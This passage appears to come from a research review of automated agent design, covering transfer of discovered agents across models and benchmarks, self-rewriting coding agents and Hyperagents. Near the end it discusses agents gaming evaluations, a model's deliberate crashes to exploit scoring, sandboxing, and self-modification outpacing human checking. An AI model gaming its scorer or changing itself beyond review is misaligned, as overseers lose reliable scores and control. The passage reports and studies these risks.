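We can't quite conclude from these numbers that the agents did harm. All ten DeepSeek scores are compared with a single score for the blank agent, 28.1% with a standard error of 2.2 points. If that score was high by luck, all ten agents would look worse by comparison. Most of the agents had also gained only one to four points on the small model, so there was little to transfer. But if those gains had carried over in full, the agents' average on DeepSeek should have been a few points above the blank agent's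 score.

Wang and colleagues read all 108 Qwen runs, which help explain the exception. With the blank agent, Qwen made every file edit with a shell command that contained the new text, and errors in the quotation marks could break the command. The successful agent has an editing tool that receives the text separately. In all eight tasks that went from failure to success, a quoting error had stopped the blank agent's edit from reaching the file.

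Wang and colleagues infer that fixes for errors common to many models transfer, while adjustments to one model's particular behavior don't. They based this explanation largely on one agent and worked it out after seeing the result. But it implies that no agent should make a comparable jump on Terminal-Bench, where models don't pass their edits through shell quoting in this way, and none did. It is also consistent with the editing tool in *Darwin Godel Machine* and the large gains from weak starting agents.

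An agent that doesn't transfer may still be a useful starting point. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two more rounds of search with the new model. On DeepSeek, the agent from a method called HarnessX rose from 24.7% to 31.2%, above the blank agent, although most of the others remained below it. They report that the best search from an old agent beat the best search from scratch on both models. That comparison is uneven because it takes the best of ten searches from old agents and the best of only two from scratch. For the two methods they ran both ways, starting from the old agent gave the higher score in three of four cases.

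Repeating the search for each model may be simpler when the search is cheap. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, optimising an agent cost about $20 per task, and the savings from using a small model covered this after 13 runs on average. *FlowSteer* (2026) transfers the designer itself. After training, the designer's weights are frozen, and it builds a new agent for each model using feedback from that model. This improved results on all six models tested.

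## Moving discovered agents to other subjects

Hu and colleagues also took the three agents that scored highest on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics benchmark, and ran them unchanged on seven other benchmarks, still using GPT-3.5. Four of these also test mathematics: GSM8K, GSM-Hard, and two older collections of English word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. The other three are DROP (reading), MMLU (a general exam) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They write in their abstract that the discovered agents "maintain superior performance even when transferred across domains and models".

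### The scores on seven benchmarks

The meta agent named the three agents Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop and Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop. The last column compares the best of the three with the best hand-designed agent, and its margin combines the two published intervals.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Dynamic Role-Playing | Structured Multimodal | Interactive Multimodal | Best gain |
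|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLM Debate, 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 ± 4.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Role Assignment, 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 | 13.2 ± 4.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Role Assignment, 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 6.1 ± 1.2 |
| SVAMP | Self-Refine, 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 3.8 |
| ASDiv | Self-Refine, 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 2.6 ± 2.8 |
| MMLU | Self-Consistency, 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 1.1 ± 4.5 |
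| GPQA | Self-Refine, 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 | −1.7 ± 4.5 |

All three agents beat every baseline by a wide margin on GSM8K and GSM-Hard. The gains were small on DROP, SVAMP and ASDiv, and the ASDiv gain could be noise. On MMLU, one agent scored slightly above the best baseline and two scored below it. On GPQA, all three scored below the best baseline, though by less than the margin of error.

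"Superior performance" therefore describes at most five of the seven benchmarks. In the main text, Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the agents "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains", but in the table below it, the Dynamic Role-Playing agent has a lower MMLU score than all seven baselines. The GPQA, SVAMP and ASDiv results appear only in the appendix. The appendix also contains a milder claim, that the agents outperform the baselines in reading and on MMLU and match them in science. "Match" is fair for GPQA, and would have described the MMLU results better than "outperform".

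The table puts the discovered agents at a slight disadvantage because it compares them with the best of seven baselines on each benchmark. Someone who had tested everything on MGSM and wanted to reuse the winner elsewhere would choose between the discovered Dynamic Role-Playing agent and the LLM Debate baseline. Comparing these two changes the size of the gains but not the pattern. The Dynamic Role-Playing agent leads by 25.9 points on GSM8K, 13.8 on GSM-Hard, 9.8 on DROP, 5.5 on SVAMP and 2.9 on ASDiv, and trails by 3.2 on MMLU and 2.8 on GPQA.

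The DROP result is the best evidence that something carries over between subjects. The Interactive Multimodal agent scored 71.9 there, although the search that produced it used only mathematics problems. That is higher than the 69.1 that OPRO reached by optimising a prompt on DROP itself, but well below the 79.4 of the agent that Meta Agent Search found on DROP. The transferred agent therefore got a little under half of the gain from searching on DROP directly. The two subjects also overlap, because DROP questions often require counting or adding up figures from the passage.

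### How new the mathematics was

MGSM, GSM8K and GSM-Hard all come from the same problems, although Hu and colleagues call the last two "held-out math domains". To make MGSM, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) took the first 250 problems from GSM8K's official test list and hired professional translators to put them into ten languages. The answers stayed the same, and the English originals serve as an eleventh version. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) uses MGSM because a model has to carry out the same reasoning steps in every language. *PAL* (2022) created GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

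Some of the questions in the GSM8K test were therefore probably MGSM problems in English. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If the researchers drew their 800 questions from these at random, the expected overlap is

800 × 250 / 1,319 ≈ 152 questions,

or 19% of the test. Suppose the best agent solved every one of these and LLM Debate solved its usual 43.6%. The overlap would then add 0.19 × 56.4 ≈ 11 points to the gain, and the other 15 points would have to come from problems outside MGSM. The true effect is probably close to zero, because the meta agent received only average scores.

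The more serious issue is that the other 81% are the same kind of problem, drawn from the same collection and solved in about the same number of steps. The 25.9-point gain is good evidence that the agents work on new questions and don't depend on the mixture of languages in MGSM. It is very weak evidence that they work in another subject, or even in another branch of mathematics.

The GSM-Hard results add less to the GSM8K results than they seem to, because the discovered agents' lead on GSM-Hard is roughly their GSM8K lead scaled down. When the numbers in the questions got bigger, the baselines kept between 39% and 50% of their GSM8K scores, and the discovered agents kept between 43% and 47%. *PAL* compared a model's reasoning on 25 pairs of questions, with and without the large number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, which suggests that the model mostly understood the problem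 but got the arithmetic wrong.

A simple remedy for bad arithmetic is to have the model write a short program and let Python do the calculation. In *PAL*, this raised the GSM-Hard score of Codex, an older OpenAI model trained on code, from 23.1% to 61.2%, about twice the score of the best transferred agent. Meta Agent Search could have written such a design, but judging by their scores, none of the three agents seems to work this way. Such a design would have had little advantage in the search, because about half of the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8, which a model can multiply without help.

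SVAMP and ASDiv are the fairest tests within mathematics, because other researchers wrote them before GSM8K existed. The gains there are only a few points, partly because the baselines already solved 78.5% of the questions on SVAMP and 89.2% on ASDiv. But the best transferred agent also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, 19% on SVAMP and 24% on ASDiv, compared with 46% on GSM8K.

### Why the agents did well on GSM8K

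Hu and colleagues take the results as evidence that the search discovers "generalizable design patterns". On this view, the agents use good ways of reasoning, such as restating a problem before solving it or checking a draft from several angles, and these help on any question that takes some thought. The DROP scores support this view, but the agents gained nothing on GPQA, which counts against it because many physics and chemistry questions need calculation too. Missing knowledge in GPT-3.5 could explain the GPQA result, as it could for the agents that the search found on GPQA itself.

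Another possible explanation is that the agents call the model more often. In *PAL*, Codex's score on GSM8K rose from 65.6% with one answer to 78.0% with a majority vote over 40. Extra calls helped the baselines less in the transfer test, where Self-Consistency, with five answers, beat a single chain of thought by only 2.9 points. The number of calls the three transferred agents make is unknown, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from extra calls.

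The agents may also have fixed a weakness that all the baselines shared. The obvious candidate is the agent framework's requirement that replies be in JSON with fixed fields, which may already have lowered the baselines' scores on MGSM. The results on the four mathematics benchmarks make this more plausible. The next table compares the transfer results with Codex's scores in *PAL*, both when it had to answer immediately and when it could reason first.

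| Benchmark | Codex, answer only | Codex, reasoning first | Gain | GPT-3.5, best baseline | GPT-3.5, best transferred agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 69.5 | 25.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 31.2 | 13.2 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 74.8 | 4.9 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 4.1 |
| ASDiv | 74.0 | 76.9 | 2.9 | 89.2 | 91.8 | 2.6 |

With the baseline agents, GPT-3.5 did better than Codex on the two easier sets but 22 points worse on GSM8K. This suggests that something was cutting GPT-3.5's reasoning short, because a model that is better at short problems wouldn't normally be so much worse at longer ones. The sets also rank in the same order by how much the transferred agents helped GPT-3.5 as by how much being allowed to reason helped Codex. We'd expect this if the discovered agents helped mainly by letting GPT-3.5 reason at the length the framework had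 prevented.

The comparison suggests that the reply format caused the gains but doesn't prove it. Codex had worked examples in its prompt and the GPT-3.5 agents had none, which probably explains some of the gap on GSM8K. Any improvement that helps mostly with longer problems would also produce the same ordering of gains.

Tam and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the format. GPT-3.5 averaged 49.3% on GSM8K when they asked for fixed JSON fields and 73.9% when they asked for the same fields in YAML, another format for labelled text. Only 0.13% of the JSON replies were unreadable, so the lower score came almost entirely from wrong answers rather than formatting errors.

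An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by running the transferred agents and the baselines with two reply formats: JSON, as before, and free text with a separate call to extract the answer. In each format, the baselines would run once with their usual number of calls and once with as many calls as the discovered agents make. The questions should come from datasets unrelated to GSM8K.

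- If the agents repair a weakness caused by the format, their lead will shrink when everyone replies in free text.
- If they win through extra calls, the lead will shrink when the baselines get the same number, even in JSON.
- If they contain generally useful ways of reasoning, they will stay ahead under all four conditions, and in other subjects that need reasoning.

The explanations can all be partly true, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. But the experiment would need an old or small model. Tam and colleagues measured GPT-4o mini at 94.6% on GSM8K in free text, so no agent using that model could gain 25.9 points.

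### Later tests with other design methods

Later researchers have moved automatically designed agents between datasets more systematically, mostly with GPT-4o mini. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) reported almost no loss in performance. Their system, MaAS, trains a small network to assemble an agent for each question from building blocks written by people, such as chain of thought and debate, with longer agents for harder questions.

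On GSM8K, MaAS scored 92.8% after training on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 92.3% after training on GSM8K itself. The plain model scored 87.5%. On MATH, MaAS scored 51.8% after training on MATH itself, 51.0% after training on GSM8K, and 50.3% after training on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The plain model scored 46.3%, so training on programming gave about 70% of the gain that training on MATH did. These gains of four or five points are not much larger than the noise in a test with at most 617 problems. MaAS also uses a menu of general-purpose blocks, which should be easier to move to another subject than a finished program.

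*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from moving designs produced by four methods, including Meta Agent Search, MaAS and AutoFlow. AutoFlow writes its designs as programs in natural language. HotpotQA tests question answering over several documents, and MBPP, like HumanEval, tests programming.

| Designed on → tested on | Plain GPT-4o mini | Meta Agent Search | AutoFlow | AFlow | MaAS |
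|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → GSM8K | 87.4 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| HumanEval → MBPP | 71.9 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| HumanEval → HotpotQA | 67.3 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 66.4 |

When designs moved between datasets within mathematics or within programming, those from AFlow and MaAS scored about two points lower than designs made for the target dataset, but still beat GPT-4o mini used alone. When designs moved from programming to question answering, all four methods scored below the plain model. The transfer test on GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern, with large gains on closely related problems and little or no gain on the two exams.

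The Meta Agent Search column is weak evidence about transfer, because its designs already scored below the plain model on the datasets where the search had found them, so they had no advantage to keep. Li and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, which builds a new design for every question and so can't lose anything by moving between datasets. They report that MaAS lost 1.7 points when moved from MATH to GSM8K, whereas its creators had reported a gain of half a point. The difference is small, but each team's result favours its own system.

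*AutoRAS* (2026) tested a learned designer in the same way. It trained a separate design policy on each of four datasets, covering exam questions, mathematics, web search and software development, and tested all four policies on MMLU and MATH. The scores ranged only from 81.7% to 83.7% on MMLU and from 56.4% to 57.4% on MATH, and the best MMLU score came from the policy trained on MATH. *AutoRAS* concludes that the policies learn regularities that hold across datasets. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained policy, so the scores could also be this close because training hardly improved the designs.

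Reusing the lessons of a search may work better than reusing the agents it found. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimised designs converge on a small family of structures, which differ by domain. Their system compares attempts from earlier searches to extract rules for combining steps and requirements for the form of the output. It then uses these to design an agent for a new task without another search. On five benchmarks it beat the leading search method, at about a thousandth of the cost for each additional task. If good structures are specific to a domain, an agent designed for mathematics shouldn't be expected to do well on a science exam, and it is more useful to keep a designer that can match structures to domains. Du and colleagues also needed explicit rules about output format, and format may have mattered a lot on GSM8K too.

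### Tasks with many steps and tools

All the tasks in the original paper are what Hu and colleagues call "single-step QA tasks", in which the agent receives a question, calls the model a number of times and returns one answer. Even the ARC agents, which can run code on the examples, submit only one solution. An agent that books a trip or repairs software has to act, look at what happened and decide what to do next. It is not clear that a committee of experts commenting on a draft answer would help with that, and the paper does not test it. The researchers list such tasks as future work.

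Zhang and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that must browse the web, read files and interpret images. The test measures how the method performs on a harder kind of task, not how well an agent found elsewhere transfers. With GPT-4o mini, Meta Agent Search averaged 6.7%, compared with 4.7% for the plain model, 16.6% for the hand-built TapeAgent and 20.7% for MaAS. Its gain over the plain model came entirely from the easiest of GAIA's three levels, since both scored 4.4% on the middle level and solved nothing on the hardest.

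Zhang and colleagues attribute Meta Agent Search's weak GAIA result to its search for a single design, since web search and file reading call for different agents. This may be right, but AgentSquare, which they also describe as searching for a single design, reached 16.3%. The tools available to each agent could matter as much as the number of designs. Meta Agent Search also did poorly in Jwalapuram and colleagues' rerun on software repair, where it scored less than half as much as Self-Consistency.

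*AutoRefine* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for transfer on practical work. It turns records of an agent's earlier runs into reusable components. It built a collection of components in each of five professional fields, including finance, healthcare and supply chains, then tested each collection, unchanged, in all five fields on the SkillFlow benchmark. In all 25 combinations, the agent did better with the components than without them. The average gain was 14.2 points within a field and 7.0 points across fields, so about half of the benefit carried over. Gains across fields ranged from 1.4 points for healthcare components in supply-chain work to 11.2 points for governance components in healthcare.

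SkillFlow is a favourable setting for such a test because it organises these tasks around a "domain-agnostic execution flow", so work in different fields probably follows much the same procedure. School mathematics and graduate chemistry have far less procedure in common. Even in SkillFlow, components from the same field gave the largest gain in four of the five fields.

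## What happens when the meta agent can also be rewritten

Hu and colleagues left it to future work to apply the search to the meta agent itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hyperagents* by running the same search with a fixed meta agent and with a rewritable one. They did the work mostly at Meta, released it in March 2026 and revised it in November. Jeff Clune co-wrote both this paper and the one on Meta Agent Search.

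Both versions repeat the same steps. The program picks a parent from the archive, a meta agent makes a modified copy of it, and the copy goes into the archive with its score if it runs. With a₀ for the initial agent, a for the parent and a′ for the child, the pseudocode differs in one line:

```
fixed meta agent:        a' = a0.Modify(a, archive)
rewritable meta agent:   a' = a.Modify(a, archive)
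```

In the fixed version, the initial agent makes every child, whereas in the rewritable version each parent makes its own children, using whatever design procedure it has inherited. If the tenth agent in the rewritable version has a better way of finding bugs, it uses that method on its own children and passes it on to them. The same method would stay in the tenth agent's code and never run if the meta agent were fixed.

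For this to work, every agent in the archive needs its own meta agent. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent a hyperagent, a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent and can edit both.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Since this is also a programming task, the agent is both task agent and meta agent. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead.

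The search ran for 80 iterations. In each one, a parent agent examined logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to produce a child agent. The child entered the archive only if it could still edit code. For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the starting agent made all the modifications, as a stand-in for the ADAS approach. They also tested versions with other parts of the system removed. Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages.

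| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) | Generated agents that can edit code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 | – |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 | – |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

The fixed meta agent achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Removing the archive hurt performance far more than keeping the meta agent fixed.

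The last column comes closer to measuring design ability. The full system produced 41 working agents in 80 attempts and the fixed meta agent produced 26, so the full system's later designers seem to have produced broken agents less often. But the version without an archive, which could also rewrite its designer, produced 26 as well. Rewriting the designer apparently helps only if the search can go back to an earlier agent after a bad change.

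These results are limited evidence because *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports only one score for each reduced version. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the fixed version's 28.0% would be a surprisingly bad run for the full system. But we don't know how much the fixed version's score varies between runs, and its deficit is five of the 50 Polyglot tasks.

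### Do good agents have good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be.

The paper borrows the word "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. To measure this after a run, the paper takes the best score among an agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. It then correlates this score with the one the search used to choose parents.

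For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' best score was 0.285 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. For the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which always uses its best agent so far as the next meta agent, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274. Even at 0.444, an agent's own score accounts for only about 20% of the variation in its descendants' best score.

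The true relationship could be stronger or weaker than the measured correlation. Scores based on a few dozen tasks are noisy, which lowers the correlation. But high-scoring agents get more children, and so more chances to produce a very good one, which raises it.

Wang and colleagues' alternative is to judge an agent by its whole clade:

estimate(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants.

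This estimate correlated with the descendants' best score at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, excluding test results that would have made the comparison circular. Each method's figures come from its own run, so they describe different sets of agents. A search guided by the new estimate found slightly better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring 56.7% against 53.3% on SWE-bench and 30.5% against 27.1% on Polyglot. Each lead amounts to two tasks. The reduction in computation was clearer, from 1,231 CPU-hours to 517 on SWE-bench, though some of it came from running more steps in parallel.

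So even in coding, where the task and self-modification are the same kind of work, an agent's skill at one only weakly predicts its skill at the other.

### Hyperagents outside coding

Outside coding, there is even less reason to expect an agent that improves at its task to also improve at modifying itself. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that learning to write better poems doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the hand-written step that turns its logs into an instruction about what to improve, and that step was written for coding. A hyperagent can edit the whole design procedure.

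The researchers deliberately made the first hyperagent very simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and is told only to modify any part of the codebase at a given location.

The program picks parents at random, with weights that favor high scores and few children. For an agent with score αᵢ and nᵢ working children, the weight is

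wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − m))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. An agent that scores exactly m and has three children gets a weight of 0.125. One that scores 0.1 lower but has no children gets 0.27, so the search is about twice as likely to pick it.

Each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a program that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn by trial and error. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made all the modifications, and GPT-4o judged the papers.

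The table gives the median of five runs on test tasks, with the published 95% interval in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Rewritable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Rewritable, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
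| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

With only five runs per version, each of these intervals stretches from the worst run to the best. This is because the highest result becomes the median in about 6% of resamples, as does the lowest, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The intervals for the two versions don't overlap, so all five rewritable runs beat all five fixed runs on both tasks, although the closest pair on the robot task differed by only 0.007. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252 for each task, so the difference between the versions, as the researchers built them, is unlikely to be due to chance.

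In the robot task, the existing reward function rewards height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Agents from the runs where the meta agent could be rewritten almost always wrote reward functions that taught the robot to jump instead.

### What the fixed meta agent was missing

A score of 0.0 on paper review mostly means that the replies were in the wrong format, so the results exaggerate the difference in reviewing ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe part of the early improvement as learning the task's interface. We can estimate the size of that part from one of their examples, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time. This suggests that an agent can score about 0.5 just by always replying "accept" in the right format, which leaves about 0.2 of the 0.710 for judging papers. The lead over the existing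 reviewer agent, 0.710 to 0.630, is within the noise of a test with 100 papers.

Even with 100 attempts and a strong model, the fixed meta agent usually failed to fix the format, probably because it couldn't see what was wrong. The meta agent's program receives the location of past evaluation results and the number of iterations left, but the initial prompt, as printed, includes only the location of the code. Unless Claude went looking for the results, it was making changes without knowing any scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the later improvement as a move away from "blind modification".

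Hyperagents presents this version as a replication of the ADAS approach, and both use a fixed designer. But this designer starts with a one-sentence prompt, while Meta Agent Search gives its designer a long prompt that includes the scored archive and the output format. So the comparison of 0.710 with 0.0 is very weak evidence of how Hyperagents would perform against Meta Agent Search.

The instruction may also have hurt the fixed version because "any part of the codebase" includes the child's meta agent. That meta agent never runs in this version, so any edits to it were wasted. The paper doesn't report how many such edits there were.

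The two versions probably also used different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues gave both the same number of iterations, but an evolved meta agent may call the model more often in each one. Testing weak agents also takes less computation, because an agent that fails the first few tasks in either domain skips the remaining tasks in both. A full run of the rewritable version used an estimated 83.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including 50.6 million for evaluation. A run in which most agents failed early would have used far fewer.

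The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. The researchers rewrote its fixed instruction step for the new tasks, so that it received the task description, the results and the logs. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, and Hyperagents' lead over it isn't statistically significant on either task. The designer is only partly fixed, because the coding agent that carries out the instructions still changes, but the result shows that a person can get most of the benefit by writing one decent prompt.

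The Darwin Gödel Machine already had a suitable hand-written step for coding, and making that step editable in Hyperagents brought no clear improvement. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues can still fairly say that Hyperagents reached a similar level without anyone tailoring it to coding.

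### Improvement@k and the transfer test

A better final agent doesn't prove that the designer got better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a "swap test", in which a researcher gives an earlier and a later designer the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares what they produce. It found that only four of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure had run this test with matched budgets.

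Zhang and colleagues' measure for this purpose is improvement@k. Take a meta agent M, a starting task agent A and a task. M makes up to k new task agents from A and its descendants, and M itself stays fixed throughout. Then

improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A,

where "best" means best on separate validation tasks. If A scores 0.40 and the new agent with the highest validation score gets 0.55 on the test, improvement@k is 0.15. Choosing by validation score avoids the selection bias in the original ARC results.

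The researchers gave hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and must predict which of four grades a human expert gave.

From each of the five earlier runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had the highest average gain over it, after multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation separating the descendant from the hyperagent. A child that gained 0.10 therefore counts for 0.06, and a great-grandchild would have to gain about 0.28 to count for as much. Like Wang and colleagues' estimate, this measure is based on an agent's descendants rather than its own score.

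They then tested the two halves separately. In each condition, a fixed meta agent had 50 iterations.

| Transferred from earlier runs | Improvement@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

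This is the best evidence in the paper. The first and third rows start from the same task agent but use different designers, so comparing them is a swap test, except that the researchers matched iterations and not computation. The worst run with an evolved meta agent beat the best run with the initial one by 0.42. The evolved designers had never worked on mathematics, so they had learned something useful beyond their original tasks. By contrast, agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of 0.0 on the same task.

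It is less clear how much the evolved meta agents had learned. The grading task starts at 0.0 because replies are in the wrong format, as in paper review, and these meta agents came from runs that had already solved that problem. But fixing the format can't explain the whole gain. According to notes that a later hyperagent wrote into its own grading prompt, the most common grade covers about 35% of solutions, so always giving that grade would score about 0.35. A score of 0.62 is well above that and not far below the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a grader that experts designed by hand.

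A simple and very useful control would be to add a sentence to the initial meta agent's prompt saying where to find the evaluation results, then rerun the test. If it then scored about 0.6, the evolved designers' advantage would be explained by the lack of that information in the original prompt. If its score stayed near zero, the evolved designers must have learned something harder to write down.

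### What the evolved meta agents added

Zhang and colleagues credit the transfer to tools that the hyperagents built for themselves without being asked. The simplest tool reads recent evaluation results and adds a summary to the meta agent's prompt. Another, a performance tracker, records each generation's score and compares the average of the last five generations with the average of the five before.

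The hyperagents also wrote a memory file that stores conclusions as well as scores. According to the notes from one run, generation 55 predicted paper decisions with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and generation 64 was better balanced, with 61% accuracy. Generation 66 accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent attributed this drop to an over-correction in generation 65 and planned to combine the critical reasoning of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64. This memory is more selective than the full archive that GPT-4o reads in Meta Agent Search. El and colleagues found no measurable benefit from that archive.

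Some hyperagents learned to check whether a reviewer was giving almost every paper the same verdict. One such check caught the agent that accepted 99% of papers, and later changes raised its accuracy from 49% to 63%. Other hyperagents noted that giving the model a checklist and decision rules worked more reliably than telling it to be "rigorous".

Some of these tools do less than their descriptions suggest. The paper presents one piece of code as strategic planning because it recommends bold changes early in a run and cautious ones late. But the code counts anything above five remaining iterations as "many", so in a run of 100 the advice changes only at the very end. One function in the performance tracker would crash as printed, because it uses a list that only another function defines. The researchers may have shortened the code for the paper, though.

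The transfer test shows that the evolved meta agents work better as a whole, but no experiment removes the tools one at a time. The summary of results is the obvious tool to remove first, because a clever strategy doesn't help a designer that can't see any scores.

### Rewriting compared with a good fixed designer

The mathematics grading results also show what rewriting adds when the designer is already good. Zhang and colleagues ran the rewritable version on this task for 200 iterations, starting from either the initial hyperagent or the transferred ones.

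| Starting point | Meta agent during the run | Iterations | Median test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | Fixed | 50 | 0.0 |
| Transferred hyperagents | Fixed | 50 | 0.630 |
| Initial hyperagent | Rewritable | 200 | 0.610 |
| Transferred hyperagents | Rewritable | 200 | 0.640 |

The difference between 0.640 and 0.610 isn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvements could accumulate from one run to the next, and the scores are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it.

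In the second row, an evolved meta agent that stayed fixed for 50 iterations did about as well as one that could keep rewriting itself for 200. Rewriting helped a lot when the designer started with a single sentence, but added almost nothing once the designer was competent. Grading may be hard to improve beyond this point, since ProofAutoGrader scores only 0.670. When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader with a transferred meta agent, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They report no run that started from ProofAutoGrader with the initial meta agent, so the evolved designer's contribution is unknown.

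Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations in all their settings. Zhang and colleagues think the fixed set of tasks may be the cause, and they say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

A later study, *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), suggests that a rewritable meta agent can miss fairly simple improvements to its own procedure. It used Hyperagents as a baseline on coding tasks, with 40 generations per run. In the median run, the generated agents solved an average of 17.0% of ten preliminary tasks, and only two (5%) did well enough for a full evaluation. When the researchers made the system revise every draft once, the average rose to 29.25%. The meta agent was free to add this step itself, and Meta Agent Search has included two rounds of revision from the start. The study was presenting a rival method, so it may not have used the best possible version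 of Hyperagents.

### What stays fixed

In the rewritable version, the hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls it makes to the model. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments it can't change the rule for choosing parents either. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

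They did open up the parent rule in a separate experiment. The search began by choosing parents at random, and the hyperagents could rewrite that rule. In all five runs they came up with versions of a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to agents that the search has rarely tried:

bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of children the agent has, N is the total number of children and c sets how much exploration matters. Averaged over paper review and robot reward design, random choice scored 0.428, the evolved rules 0.491 and the researchers' own rule 0.532. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the order gives no reason to think that the evolved rules were better than the hand-written one.

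Letting agents rewrite the evaluator would be riskier. An agent that can change how it is scored can raise its score without getting better at the task. GPT-5.3-Codex's deliberate crashes show that coding agents will exploit weaknesses in scoring. Zhang and colleagues keep the test tasks away from the agents so that the agents can't copy the answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training score.

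They also ran all generated code in isolated containers with time limits and no general internet access, and published the logs. These precautions suit a system that makes a hundred changes per run, each of which a person could read. The researchers warn that more capable systems might change themselves faster than people can check the changes, which could make such safeguards hard to maintain.

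## Whether designing better agents counts as recursive self-improvement

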